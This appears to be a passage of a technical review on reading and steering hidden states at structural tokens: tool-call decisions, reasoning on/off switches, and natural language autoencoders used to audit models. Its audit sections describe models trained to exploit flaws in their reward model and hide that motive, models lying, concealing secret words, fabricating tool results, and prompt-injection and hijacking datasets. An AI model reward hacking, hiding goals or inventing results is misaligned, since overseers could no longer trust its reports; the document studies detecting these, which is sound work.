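In a reasoning model, the call-opening token may come hundreds of tokens after the prompt. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) probed Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B before, during and after their reasoning. Before any reasoning, the probes predicted whether the model would call a tool with an AUROC above 0.90 on both benchmarks tested. AUROC dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The prediction before reasoning agreed with the one at the end more than 80% of the time.

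The researchers built a steering direction from the states before reasoning. Steering with it flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, while a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one example, the user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play songs. With steering, it described the volume tool in its reasoning as a way to play the song, and called the tool with the volume at 100.

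This suggests that visible reasoning can justify a call the model was already likely to make. The result doesn't show how much the state before reasoning determines the outcome, because the researchers kept adding the direction while the model reasoned. Both benchmarks also test whether the available tools suit the request, so the prompt alone may often make the right decision clear.

A decision can form much later. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, found that hidden states predicted the action no better than the text did for the first three quarters of the reasoning. The AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, then reached 0.976 at the end.

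Even a probe that scores well just before a token may not be detecting a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined places where a model's reasoning was about to mention a possible answer. In several tests, probes predicted the answer about to appear far better than the model's final answer, although in another setting they predicted the final answer better. As with refusal, a probe just before a call-opening token might detect only the next token. To show that the model had decided earlier, the probe would have to predict the call from further back and do better than a classifier that sees only the text.

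### Which tool to name

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, study which tool a model chooses once a call has begun. They start the model's reply with plain text that opens a call and ends with the quotation mark before the tool's name, then read and edit the hidden state at that quotation mark. Their results therefore concern which tool the model names, not whether it would have called one.

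For each tool, they average the states from two or three example requests:

tool vector = (sum of the states for the example requests) ÷ (number of requests).

To predict the tool for a new request, they find the tool vector with the highest cosine similarity to its state. To move the model from tool A to tool B, they use

steering direction = tool vector of B − tool vector of A,

new state = old state + 0.7 × steering direction.

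Suppose each state has only two numbers, and the vectors for the weather and search tools are (4, 1) and (1, 4). The steering direction from weather to search is then (−3, 3). A request for the weather in Tokyo has the state (3.8, 1.2), with a cosine of nearly 1 to the weather vector and 0.52 to the search vector. Adding 0.7 times the steering direction changes the state to (1.7, 3.3), which lowers the cosine to the weather vector to 0.66 and raises the cosine to the search vector to 0.97.

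In Gemma 3 4B, an edit of this kind replaced a weather call containing "Tokyo" with a search call containing "weather in Tokyo". The arguments changed to suit the new tool, but they changed about as much when the researchers wrote the new tool's name into the prompt. The model can therefore adapt the arguments by reading the new name.

The main test used 15 tools, which make 210 ordered pairs, and requests that had not been used to compute the tool vectors. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering switched the call to the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models called the target tool in at most 1% of pairs.

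Many of the failures occurred because the researchers edited the last layer at one position, which can change only the next token. Four tool names began with "get", so steering a weather request toward the news tool promoted a token the model was already going to write, and the model then completed the name as get_weather. The edit therefore could not switch any of the 12 pairs within that group. From each of the other 11 tools, it could reach at most one of the four, which rules out another 33 pairs and leaves 165. In the three strongest models, the edit switched 161 to 163 of these.

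Other failures reflect the tool vectors themselves. Steering never switched the call between near-synonyms such as send_email and send_message, whose vectors are almost parallel. With real software tools from the ToolBench benchmark, it usually moved the call to the right domain, such as finance, but moved it to the intended tool in only 23% to 37% of pairs.

### Is it the model's choice or the topic of the request?

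A tool vector might record only what the request is about. Wu and colleagues tested this with a small sentence encoder that was given the request but not the tool list or the language model's hidden states. On a standard benchmark of tool calls, the encoder identified the right tool 81% of the time. Tool vectors did so 53% to 74% of the time in three chat models, which wrote the correct name in 90% to 95% of cases. Identifying the right tool from a hidden state is therefore weak evidence that the state contains a choice.

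The steering results are better evidence, although an edit at the last layer could work just by raising the score of the target tool's name. The researchers compared the steering direction with one designed only to raise that score. The steering direction switched more calls in the middle layers of the three models tested, but the score-raising direction worked at least as well at the last layer. When the researchers removed the parts of the steering direction that directly raised the score of any tool's name, it kept 92% to 100% of its switches at the layers where its advantage was greatest, but almost none at the last layer.

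Steering also switched the tool choice in 52% of pairs in Gemma 3 4B and 44% in Qwen 3 4B when all the tools concerned airline bookings, so broad topic can't explain those switches. Part of the choice therefore seems to exist before the model begins to turn it into a tool name, at least for tools that differ clearly in purpose.

Tool vectors can also help predict errors, because the model is more likely to name the wrong tool when a request is almost equally similar to its two closest tool vectors. In the two-number example, the gap between these two similarities was about 0.48 before steering, so an error would look unlikely. The size of this gap ranked wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 in four models, and it did better than the model's confidence in the first token of the tool's name in three of the four. Comparing the probabilities of the full names worked about as well but took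 longer. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, too few to set a threshold.

It would be safer to respond to the warning by checking the call than by replacing it. On 20 airline tasks, substituting the tool that the vectors predicted changed the success rate by between −30 and +5 percentage points across five models.

### Is the delimiter an anchor?

The opening delimiter makes visible a decision to call a tool that the model made earlier. Cheng and colleagues tested the last 20 tokens before generation and could predict the call from many of them, in most layers. The last prompt token stands out more for its causal role. In Qwen3-8B, the effect of the verb has moved to this token by layer 24, and a change there is enough to reverse the decision on the selected prompts.

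That makes the last prompt token a reasonable place to take a reading when a model calls a tool immediately. When the model reasons first or opens a call partway through a reply, the overseer can't know in advance which token will precede the delimiter. A second reading at the end of the reasoning would help, as it would for refusal, but some calls will begin at other points.

The tool's name follows the delimiter in a fixed format, so an overseer knows where to read the hidden state for the model's choice of tool. But the model is about to write that name in plain text, and the application can inspect the complete call before running it. Reading the hidden state is therefore useful mainly for learning what the call's text doesn't show, such as whether the model could have managed without the tool or was close to choosing another.

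The token that closes the call might be a better place to look for such information, because it can attend to the tool's name and all the arguments, and it comes before the application acts. These experiments concentrate on earlier positions, so they don't show whether the state at the closing token reveals anything about a call that the call's text does not.

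## Tokens that switch reasoning on or off

A developer or user puts a mode-switch token in the prompt to influence what the model does next, whereas the token that opens a tool call marks a decision the model has already made. Hybrid reasoning models respond to mode-switch tokens. They write out a long chain of reasoning before the answer when reasoning is on, and are meant to answer directly when it is off. If the token reliably set the mode, an overseer could tell from that one position in the prompt how the model would handle a request.

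Some models have more than two reasoning settings. According to *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss has high, medium and low levels of effort, and Seed-OSS accepts a limit on the number of reasoning tokens, while Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.5 have an on-off switch.

### How a model learns two modes

Developers usually create the two modes by fine-tuning a model on example replies, with a control token in each prompt. In the "think" examples, the reply starts with a token that opens a reasoning block, followed by the reasoning, a token that closes the block, and the answer. The "no-think" examples have the same format, but the block is empty. Qwen3's developers first trained the model on reasoning alone, then on a mixture of both kinds of example.

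The opening and closing tokens divide the reply into reasoning and answer, but they don't change how the network computes. After the closing token, the model still generates one token at a time with the same weights. An answer follows because training has made it the most likely continuation.

*SwiReasoning* (Shi, Asi and colleagues, 2025) allows for this in a method that alternates between reasoning in words and reasoning in vectors. After a certain number of switches, the method inserts the closing token to "encourage rather than enforce" an end to the reasoning. To force an answer, it also adds "The final answer is" and limits how many more tokens the model can write.

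### Reasoning with the switch off

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares both modes of Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an earlier model without a reasoning mode. AIME24 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 is an easier set. The last column counts words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" across all replies.

| Benchmark | Model and mode | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words |
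|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | Qwen3-8B, think | 63.3% | 11,394 | 12,184 |
| AIME24 | Qwen3-8B, no-think | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
| AIME24 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B, think | 92.8% | 4,384 | 83,703 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B, no-think | 82.9% | 958 | 646 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.9% | 703 | 0 |

Turning thinking off shortened replies on AIME24 by almost two thirds and removed more than 98% of the reflection words, but the replies were still more than twice as long as the older model's. In one no-think reply, Qwen3-8B left the reasoning block empty, worked through a geometry problem in the answer, wrote "Wait" partway through to correct itself, and still got the problem wrong. Researchers call this "reasoning leakage."

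Counting reflection words understates the leakage. In another run on AIME24, Qwen3-8B used only 24 of these words across all its no-think replies, but a second model judged that 98% of the replies contained reasoning outside the block.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Qwen3-8B and the older model differ in much more than the switch. The paper's example prompt also tells the model to "reason step by step", so some of the reasoning may come from that instruction.

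Wang and colleagues dealt with the first problem by training separate models from the same starting point. On MATH500, a model trained only on direct answers averaged 430 tokens and used no reflection words, while a hybrid model in no-think mode averaged 2,971 tokens and used 64,622 reflection words. The hybrid used only one reflection word on AIME24, so leakage varies greatly with the task. They reduced the leakage by using more training data, taking the reasoning examples and direct answers from different questions, adding more direct answers, and teaching reasoning first. On MATH500, these changes cut no-think replies from 1,085 to 585 tokens and reflection words from 5,917 to 522.

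Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, avoided the second problem by asking only for a final answer in a box. They tested six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, with reasoning turned off, or set to its minimum for Gemini. They used GPT-5.5 to judge whether the text before the answer contained an explicit reasoning step, and its judgments agreed with those of human annotators 98.8% of the time. The table shows the share of replies with such a step.

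| Type of question | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, plus an instruction not to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The open-ended questions were mathematics problems, which might need more reasoning in any format. To test the effect of format, the researchers rewrote the multiple-choice questions in other formats for Qwen3-32B. The model reasoned visibly in 87% of replies to the original questions, but in only 37% when it had to say whether a proposed answer was correct. So the format of a question affects whether the model reasons visibly, even when the control token and the underlying problem stay the same.

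The models' accuracy also seems to depend on the reasoning they write. On open-ended questions, telling them not to reason lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points in the five models whose reasoning could be fully disabled. Lei and colleagues started four models' replies with "The answer is" and an open box to get them to answer first. Some replies still contained reasoning inside the box, but accuracy fell from 84% to 33%.

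The switch also has a stronger effect in some models than in others. Across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and code, Ning and colleagues found that turning reasoning off cut gpt-oss-20B's average reply from 19,700 tokens to 800. Qwen3.5-2B's average fell only from 26,600 to 14,000, more than four times DeepSeek-V3.1's average with reasoning on.

A control token can't guarantee a mode because it affects the reply in the same way as any other token in the prompt. Later positions can draw on it through attention, but they also draw on the question, the other instructions and the reply so far. When the token turns reasoning off, training makes a direct answer more likely but doesn't rule out reasoning. The token reliably shows an overseer which mode the developer or user requested, but the overseer has to examine the reply to find out which mode the model used.

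### The two modes in the hidden states

The modes also differ in the model's internal state. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, studied Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B on 120 competition mathematics problems. They averaged the layer-20 state over all generated tokens in each mode, then subtracted the no-think average from the think average to get a think direction. In no-think mode, they added a multiple of this direction to the state at every generated token. In all three models, the best setting closed roughly 70% of the accuracy gap between the modes and brought phrases typical of reasoning to 89% to 97% of their usual density in think mode. The direction therefore has a causal effect on the mode, though much of the accuracy gain may come from the extra reasoning the model writes out.

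The researchers used this direction to examine models that had received further training in no-think mode, which developers use to improve quick answers. They measured how far training had moved the hidden states along the think direction, removed that shift, and calculated

share due to shift = (accuracy after training − accuracy with shift removed) ÷ (accuracy after training − accuracy before training).

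If training raises accuracy from 20% to 40% and removing the shift toward think mode lowers it to 30%, the removal has undone half of the gain. In nine trained models that had improved and moved toward think mode, removing the shift undid 42% to 79% of the gain. Comparable changes in a random direction had almost no effect on accuracy. Much of the apparent improvement in direct answering therefore depended on the model becoming more like its think mode.

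In one version of Qwen3-8B, training moved the no-think states by 66% of the original distance between the two modes, but moved the think states by only 10%. The control token stayed the same, but the internal mode it produced changed. An overseer who relies on a mode-switch token would need to recheck its effect after every round of training.

These measurements show that the mode can be read across the generated text, but they don't show that the control token is a good place to read it. A direct answer can also involve reasoning that never appears in the text. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's hidden states changed more at each step with reasoning off than with it on, and suggests that the model compresses its reasoning into fewer tokens. Larger changes could have other causes, but a short reply is weak evidence that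 the model did little reasoning.

### Using the token to route computation

If leakage occurs partly because both modes share the same weights, one remedy is to separate some of them. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives every layer two MLPs, one for each mode. A fixed rule finds the last control token in the input and selects the matching MLPs in all layers for the entire reply. The model doesn't learn this rule, so the content of the question can't change which MLPs it uses. Each training example updates only the MLPs for its own mode, plus the attention layers and other shared parts. Only one MLP runs per layer, so each token needs no more computation than in an ordinary model.

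The researchers converted two existing models to this design by copying their MLPs, then trained each on 27,000 examples of reasoning and 27,000 direct answers. For comparison, they trained ordinary versions on the same data. The table shows results in no-think mode. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and benchmark | Design | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words per reply |
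|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME24 | Ordinary | 35.3% | 8,665 | 6.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME24 | Two MLPs | 44.7% | 4,101 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | Ordinary | 46.0% | 2,514 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | Two MLPs | 45.9% | 736 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME24 | Ordinary | 3.3% | 1,037 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME24 | Two MLPs | 26.0% | 1,329 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA-Diamond | Ordinary | 30.0% | 2,910 | 3.22 |
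| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA-Diamond | Two MLPs | 30.0% | 3,857 | 0.00 |

In Qwen3-4B on AIME24, separate MLPs cut reflection words by a factor of 17 and halved the length of replies, while accuracy in think mode stayed at about 60%. The factor of 17 depends on the baseline. The publicly released hybrid version of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.17 reflection words per reply on AIME24, fewer than the version with separate MLPs, although its replies averaged 12,506 tokens and 23.3% were correct. In Qwen2.5-7B, separate MLPs made replies longer on both benchmarks.

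The architecture guarantees which MLPs run, but it doesn't guarantee how the model behaves. Replies of 4,101 tokens are too long to be direct answers. The two modes still share their attention layers, and the no-think MLPs started as copies of MLPs from a model that already reasoned at length.

Even this limited guarantee helps with oversight. In an ordinary hybrid model, an overseer has to infer from the reply or hidden states how the control token affected the computation. Here the routing rule sets part of that effect, and the overseer can determine that part from the input alone. But because the last control token determines the route, the developer has to prevent untrusted text, such as a web page, from supplying one.

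### Ordinary words that act as switches

Within a chain of reasoning, ordinary words can also signal a change in the kind of reasoning. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) took reasoning from two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, split it into steps at each blank line, and had other language models classify the steps. More than 90% of steps that began with "Wait" were reflection, such as checking or correcting earlier work, and more than 95% of those that began with "Alternatively" explored a different approach. "Thus" was less specific, introducing new deductions and final conclusions about equally often.

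These figures don't show that "Wait" causes what follows. The classifiers' input includes the opening word, so a step could count as reflection partly because it began with "Wait". A separate experiment gives some evidence that opening words in general affect what follows, though it didn't isolate the effect of "Wait". A model with 32 billion parameters generated the first token of each step, and a 7-billion-parameter model generated the rest. The larger model supplied only 2.9% of the tokens, mostly connecting words such as "So" and "Wait", but average accuracy rose by 6.2%.

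Whatever leads a model to write "Wait" must already be present in the hidden state just before it. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) examined the states before "wait" in a DeepSeek-trained Llama model and found a small set of features that made the word more or less likely. Changing these features produced different kinds of reasoning, such as starting again or double-checking. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found directions that increased or reduced backtracking and expressions of uncertainty.

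The blank line may therefore be a better place to read the decision than the word. In a DeepSeek-trained Qwen model, a token containing a blank line came directly before "wait" 81% of the time and before "alternatively" 95% of the time, according to earlier work cited by Ling and colleagues. An overseer could read the model's state at each blank line to predict what kind of step comes next, though some changes of direction will begin elsewhere.

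### Removing the words

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model needs words like "wait" to reflect on difficult problems. They made eight words and phrases, including "wait", "hmm", "however" and "but", much less likely to appear in the replies of a DeepSeek-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH500, accuracy barely changed at any level of difficulty, and replies became about 1,000 tokens shorter.

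They also found that inserting a single "wait" into replies that had none raised the probability of another about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. That probability may still be small if it started low, but the increase could help explain how some models get stuck in repeated checking.

Ling and colleagues tested a similar method, NoWait, on four benchmarks. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was unchanged and replies became 17% shorter. In a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points and replies became 14% shorter. They limited every reply to 4,096 tokens, so blocking the words may have helped partly by letting the models finish within the limit. The results might be less favourable with a higher limit.

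*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) reports the opposite result for words chosen from positions where the hidden state carried the most information about the correct answer. Blocking these words clearly reduced accuracy, while blocking the same number of other tokens had little effect. According to Ding and colleagues, the chosen words include "therefore" as well as "wait" and "hmm", so one possible explanation is that some of them do more to move the solution forward.

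The word "Wait" is a sign of reflection but not a reliable way to control it, because a model can often do without it. The model can check its work using different words, so a monitor that counted only "wait" and "hmm" would miss some reflection, just as it would have missed most of Qwen3-8B's leaked reasoning on AIME24.

### The think tokens themselves

Researchers have published little on what the hidden states at the opening and closing think tokens contain, or on whether those states affect the answer. Most of the relevant experiments study the text around these tokens.

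The probes that Esakkiraja and colleagues used to predict tool calls come closest, because they read the model's state just before reasoning begins and again as it ends. The study also compared steering in Qwen3-4B with reasoning on and off. On one benchmark, the strongest steering turned 62% of text replies into tool calls with reasoning on and 29% with it off. It stopped 49% of calls with reasoning on and 18% with it off. Steering may have had more effect with reasoning on because the researchers added the steering direction at every generated token, and reasoning produces many more tokens. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that refusal can also be read near the end of the prompt, before visible reasoning starts. None of these results shows that the think tokens hold more information than their neighbours.

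The closing token can attend to all the reasoning before it, so it could in principle hold a summary. *Think Clearly* (2025) found that parts of the reasoning that contributed to the answer tended to receive high attention from the closing token, and used these attention scores to decide which parts to delete. But the answer doesn't have to depend on such a summary, because its tokens can also attend directly to the reasoning. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) found that they do, and that their attention moves from earlier to later parts of the reasoning as the answer progresses. A probe at the closing token could therefore miss information that the model uses later.

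Patching experiments also suggest that ordinary reasoning tokens hold much of what the model needs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a method in which a model handles the same question twice, once with a request for step-by-step reasoning and once with a request for the answer alone. The researchers then copy the hidden state from one reasoning token into the last prompt position of the direct-answer run. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) used such patches on school mathematics problems and found that a single state could lead to the correct answer, even when the original reasoning had ended in a wrong one. States from verbs and names worked more often than states from numbers and mathematical symbols.

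*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) patches the tokens that begin and end reasoning, among other positions, but it studies models that reason in a few vectors instead of text. To test an ordinary hybrid model, researchers could run the same question with reasoning on and off, copy the hidden state at the control token or one of the think tokens from one run to the other, and check whether the reply switches modes. The closing think token is the most promising of these for an overseer because it comes after all the reasoning, and the model computes the first token of the answer from the hidden state there.

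## Which positions tell an auditor most

Each token discussed so far suits a particular question, such as whether a refusal is coming or which tool the model will name, but an auditor often doesn't know what to ask. A model might have a hidden goal, obey an instruction buried in a web page, or invent a result, and a probe for one of these problems would miss the others. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) turn the hidden state at any position into a short, readable text, so researchers can use them to compare structural tokens with all the others.

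### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The first is a verbalizer. It receives a hidden state at a point in its prompt where a word's starting vector would normally go, and writes a few short passages describing it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only this explanation and tries to reproduce the hidden state. Training adjusts both models to reduce

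loss = average squared distance between the original state and the reconstructed one.

Nobody knows the correct description of a hidden state, so training can't reward the verbalizer for matching it. The method relies instead on the idea that a text good enough to rebuild the state must contain much of its information. The researchers measure success as

variance explained = 1 − (loss ÷ loss from always guessing the average state).

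If always guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the NLA's loss is 0.15, the variance explained is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require readable text, and in some early runs the verbalizer wrote gibberish that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers therefore first train the verbalizer on Claude's summaries of the text before each position, then penalise it for drifting too far from that style.

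Anthropic also tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs) help with an audit. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in the model that scores its answers, and to hide that it does so. Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that AI auditors with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. In the successful audits, NLA explanations that mentioned the motive were most common at the "Assistant" token just before the reply.

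An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state it reads, so reading every position in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Random sampling can miss a lot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's replies to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. In a blackmail scenario, this method detected suspicion less often than Claude openly stated it, apparently because the statements took up only a small part of very long replies.

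### False claims in the explanations

NLAs often make false claims about the text the model is processing. In one example from Anthropic, the explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims repeated at several nearby positions were more likely to be true. They advise reading explanations for their themes and confirming important findings by other methods.

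An auditor can check claims about the text against the transcript but has no such check for claims about the model's reasoning. Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that reconstruction does not provide one either. Suppose an explanation links a hidden state to words like "sorry" and adds that the model has decided to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to identify the state, the reconstructor can succeed even if the second part is false.

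*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a similar idea by comparing how well different accounts of a hidden state reconstruct it. The true account did better than an account of a different state in all 320 comparisons, but it beat a fluent account of the same state with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also describes cases where reconstruction depends on wording whose stated meaning is false. An explanation can therefore be specific to a hidden state without describing it reliably.

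Further training does not reliably solve the problem. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in the Claude experiments, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that in three open models it rose as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had more success with a short final phase of training that rewarded accurate claims about the text and penalised false ones. Using this reward throughout training made the explanations vague. The reward did not cover claims about the model's inner state, so the improvement gives no direct reason to trust those claims more.

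### A comparison of every position

In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated an explanation for every token in their transcripts, including template tokens. They produced 4,705,657 explanations across Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. A separate language model read each explanation on its own and judged whether it was relevant to the threat.

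| Dataset | Threat | Positions with a relevant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | An instruction inserted into the user's data | 13–25% |
| Tensor Trust | A human-written attempt to hijack a model guarding an access code | 68–86% |
| Liars' Bench | A lie by the model | 1–2% |
| Taboo models | A secret word the model hints at but never states | 16–30% |

Liars' Bench covered two models and the other datasets covered all four, giving 14 combinations of dataset and model.

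The taboo models also provide a check that explanations reflect the hidden state and aren't just guesses from the text. Each base model had three versions, one concealing "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". On prompt and template tokens that were identical for all three, the explanations named the right word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%.

The researchers then tested 13 signals that might identify useful positions before the verbalizer runs. Four describe the model's next-token predictions, such as its uncertainty, four describe its attention, and five describe the hidden state's size, its concentration in a few coordinates, or its change from one token to the next. A hidden-state signal worked best in 11 of the 14 combinations and an attention signal in the other three. The highest AUROC was 0.796. The same signal could also mean opposite things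 in different settings. Relevant positions had high uncertainty in the taboo models but low uncertainty in OpenPromptInjection.

For comparison, the researchers built a ranker that uses only the structure of the chat, without running the model. Its inputs are a token's position, the length of the transcript, the token's chat role, whether the token belongs to the input, the template region or the reply, and its position within that part. They trained the ranker on the relevance labels from four fifths of the transcripts and tested it on the rest. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.94, and it beat the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations, losing narrowly for the two Gemma models on Tensor Trust.

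Suppose an auditor reads 5% of the positions and succeeds if at least one explanation is relevant. The table gives the success rate as a share of the rate from reading every position. In the last column, success requires three relevant explanations.

| Dataset | Random positions | Chat-structure ranker | Ranker, three explanations required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 0.761 | 0.995 | 0.785 |
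| Taboo models | 0.594 | 0.958 | 0.568 |
| Tensor Trust | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

We can't judge the ranker on Tensor Trust, because most positions there are relevant and random choice already succeeds every time. The ranker's gains on the other two datasets are substantial. The stricter test is especially hard for the taboo models because their transcripts have a median length of 74 tokens, so the auditor reads only about four explanations.

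On Liars' Bench, the ranker kept 0.813 of full success, the lowest of the four figures, but relevant explanations are also much rarer there. When the auditor reads eight positions per transcript, 16% of the ranker's choices are relevant for Gemma 27B and 22% for Llama, compared with 1% and 2% of all positions.

### When the top-ranked token is useless

An auditor who can read only one explanation per transcript would read the one at the position a signal ranks highest. Excluding Tensor Trust, relevant positions are fairly uncommon in ten combinations. In seven of those, the position that the best single signal ranked highest was not relevant in any transcript.

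In five of the seven cases, the signal fails because of how it is defined. One signal measures how much of the hidden state's squared length lies in a few dominant coordinates. It is highest at tokens with massive activations. These are mostly the first token and delimiters, and their hidden states barely depend on the input. Another favours positions where the attention heads agree, which also picks out the first token.

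AUROC can be high even when the top-ranked position is irrelevant. Suppose a transcript has 40 relevant positions and 160 irrelevant ones, which makes 6,400 pairs. Ranking one irrelevant position above all the relevant ones gets 40 pairs wrong, which lowers the AUROC by only about 0.006. But an auditor who reads only the top-ranked position will read an irrelevant one every time this happens.

Combining two signals raised the share of transcripts in which the first choice was relevant from zero to 59%, 63% and 77% in three of the four taboo models. In the fourth, Gemma 12B, the share was only 1%.

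### What the ranker learned

The ranker learned from labelled examples in which the threat was always in the same part of the conversation, so its success doesn't show that template tokens hold the most information. In OpenPromptInjection, the attacker's instruction is in the user's message, and positions inside the instruction were 13 to 66 times as likely to have a relevant explanation as other positions in that message. A ranker could do well by learning where such instructions usually appear, without choosing any template tokens.

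An attacker who put the instruction somewhere else could therefore make the ranker much less useful. A better test would move the threat to different places in new transcripts, or train the ranker on one dataset and test it on another. The auditor also has to run the verbalizer on many positions first to get labels for training the ranker.

The comparison with single signals is not quite even, because the labels set a separate weight for each of the ranker's structural features but determine only whether high or low values of a signal are better. Torrielli and colleagues also tested pairs of signals, using the labels to choose the best pair and its weights. The ranker still chose relevant positions more often than the best pair in 11 of the 14 combinations with one explanation per transcript, and in 12 with eight. A classifier trained on all 13 signals would be a stronger baseline.

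A relevant explanation also isn't necessarily evidence of an attack. In OpenPromptInjection, explanations at the system message were judged relevant 28% to 47% of the time, more often than those inside the injected instruction in every model. The system message contains an ordinary instruction, which can satisfy the judge's question without any attack, so the ranker could score well by choosing the system message. Explanations that explicitly described an injected or overridden instruction appeared at only 5 to 181 of roughly 110,000 positions per model, but almost all of them were inside the injected text.

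Liars' Bench has a similar problem. For Llama, 67.5% of the relevant explanations were in system messages, and most of the relevant explanations came from conversations whose system prompt told the model to lie. Some may describe that instruction rather than the lie.

### The template region in the rankings

Torrielli and colleagues also examined which parts of the conversation the signals ranked highest. For each dataset, they chose the best pair of signals and averaged that pair's rankings within each part, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the input with the template region between the input and the reply.

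| Dataset | Average rank of template region minus input |
|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | +0.22 to +0.40 |
| Tensor Trust | +0.06 to +0.38 |
| Taboo models | −0.08 to +0.20 |
| Liars' Bench | −0.40 to −0.32 |

The template region ranked above the input for every model on the first two datasets and for three of the four taboo models, but far below it on Liars' Bench. These ranks are predictions from the signals, and on Liars' Bench they don't match the explanations themselves. For Gemma 27B, 3.6% of explanations in the template region were relevant, compared with 0.9% in the input, and for Llama the figures were 4.2% and 2.2%. The template region was therefore a better place to look than its rank implied, though more than 95% of its explanations didn't mention deception.

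The highest-ranked of the five template tokens varied between models, so the region is easier to recommend than any particular token. An auditor can also read the region before the model starts its reply.

### The best position depends on the question

Bazzani and Mossing compared two kinds of hidden information in Qwen3-8B. In taboo versions of the model, explanations mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. For the second kind, they gave the model clerical tasks it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Explanations were about equally likely to reveal the invention at any position within the false result.

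This difference matters if an auditor averages several hidden states before running the verbalizer to save money. Averaging 16 positions shrinks a signal present at only one of them to a sixteenth of its size, but keeps a signal present at all 16 at full size while unrelated details tend to cancel out. Averaging made the secret word harder to recover, but it helped reveal fabrications until the averaging window became longer than the false result.

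An auditor looking for fabrication should therefore read the part of the reply that might be false. The template tokens come earlier and could at most reveal an intention to invent something. Role probes are similarly limited because they work at the words of a message, not its opening marker.

The choice of layer matters too. For six of the secret words, Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA worked better on hidden states from an earlier layer than on those from the layer it was trained on. In Anthropic's audit of Haiku 3.5, an NLA trained on a later layer revealed some of the model's odd preferences but not the motive behind them.

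Some information may not be readable at any position. Bazzani and Mossing tried to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, but none of their improvements to the NLA helped much. They suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done under different conditions.

### Plans at newlines

Structural tokens also occur within ordinary text. A line break in a poem is a natural place to look for a plan, because the model has read one line and has to end the next with a rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a first line about a carrot, ending in "grab it", and the model ended its second line in "rabbit". The explanation of the model's internal state at the newline already mentioned a rabbit.

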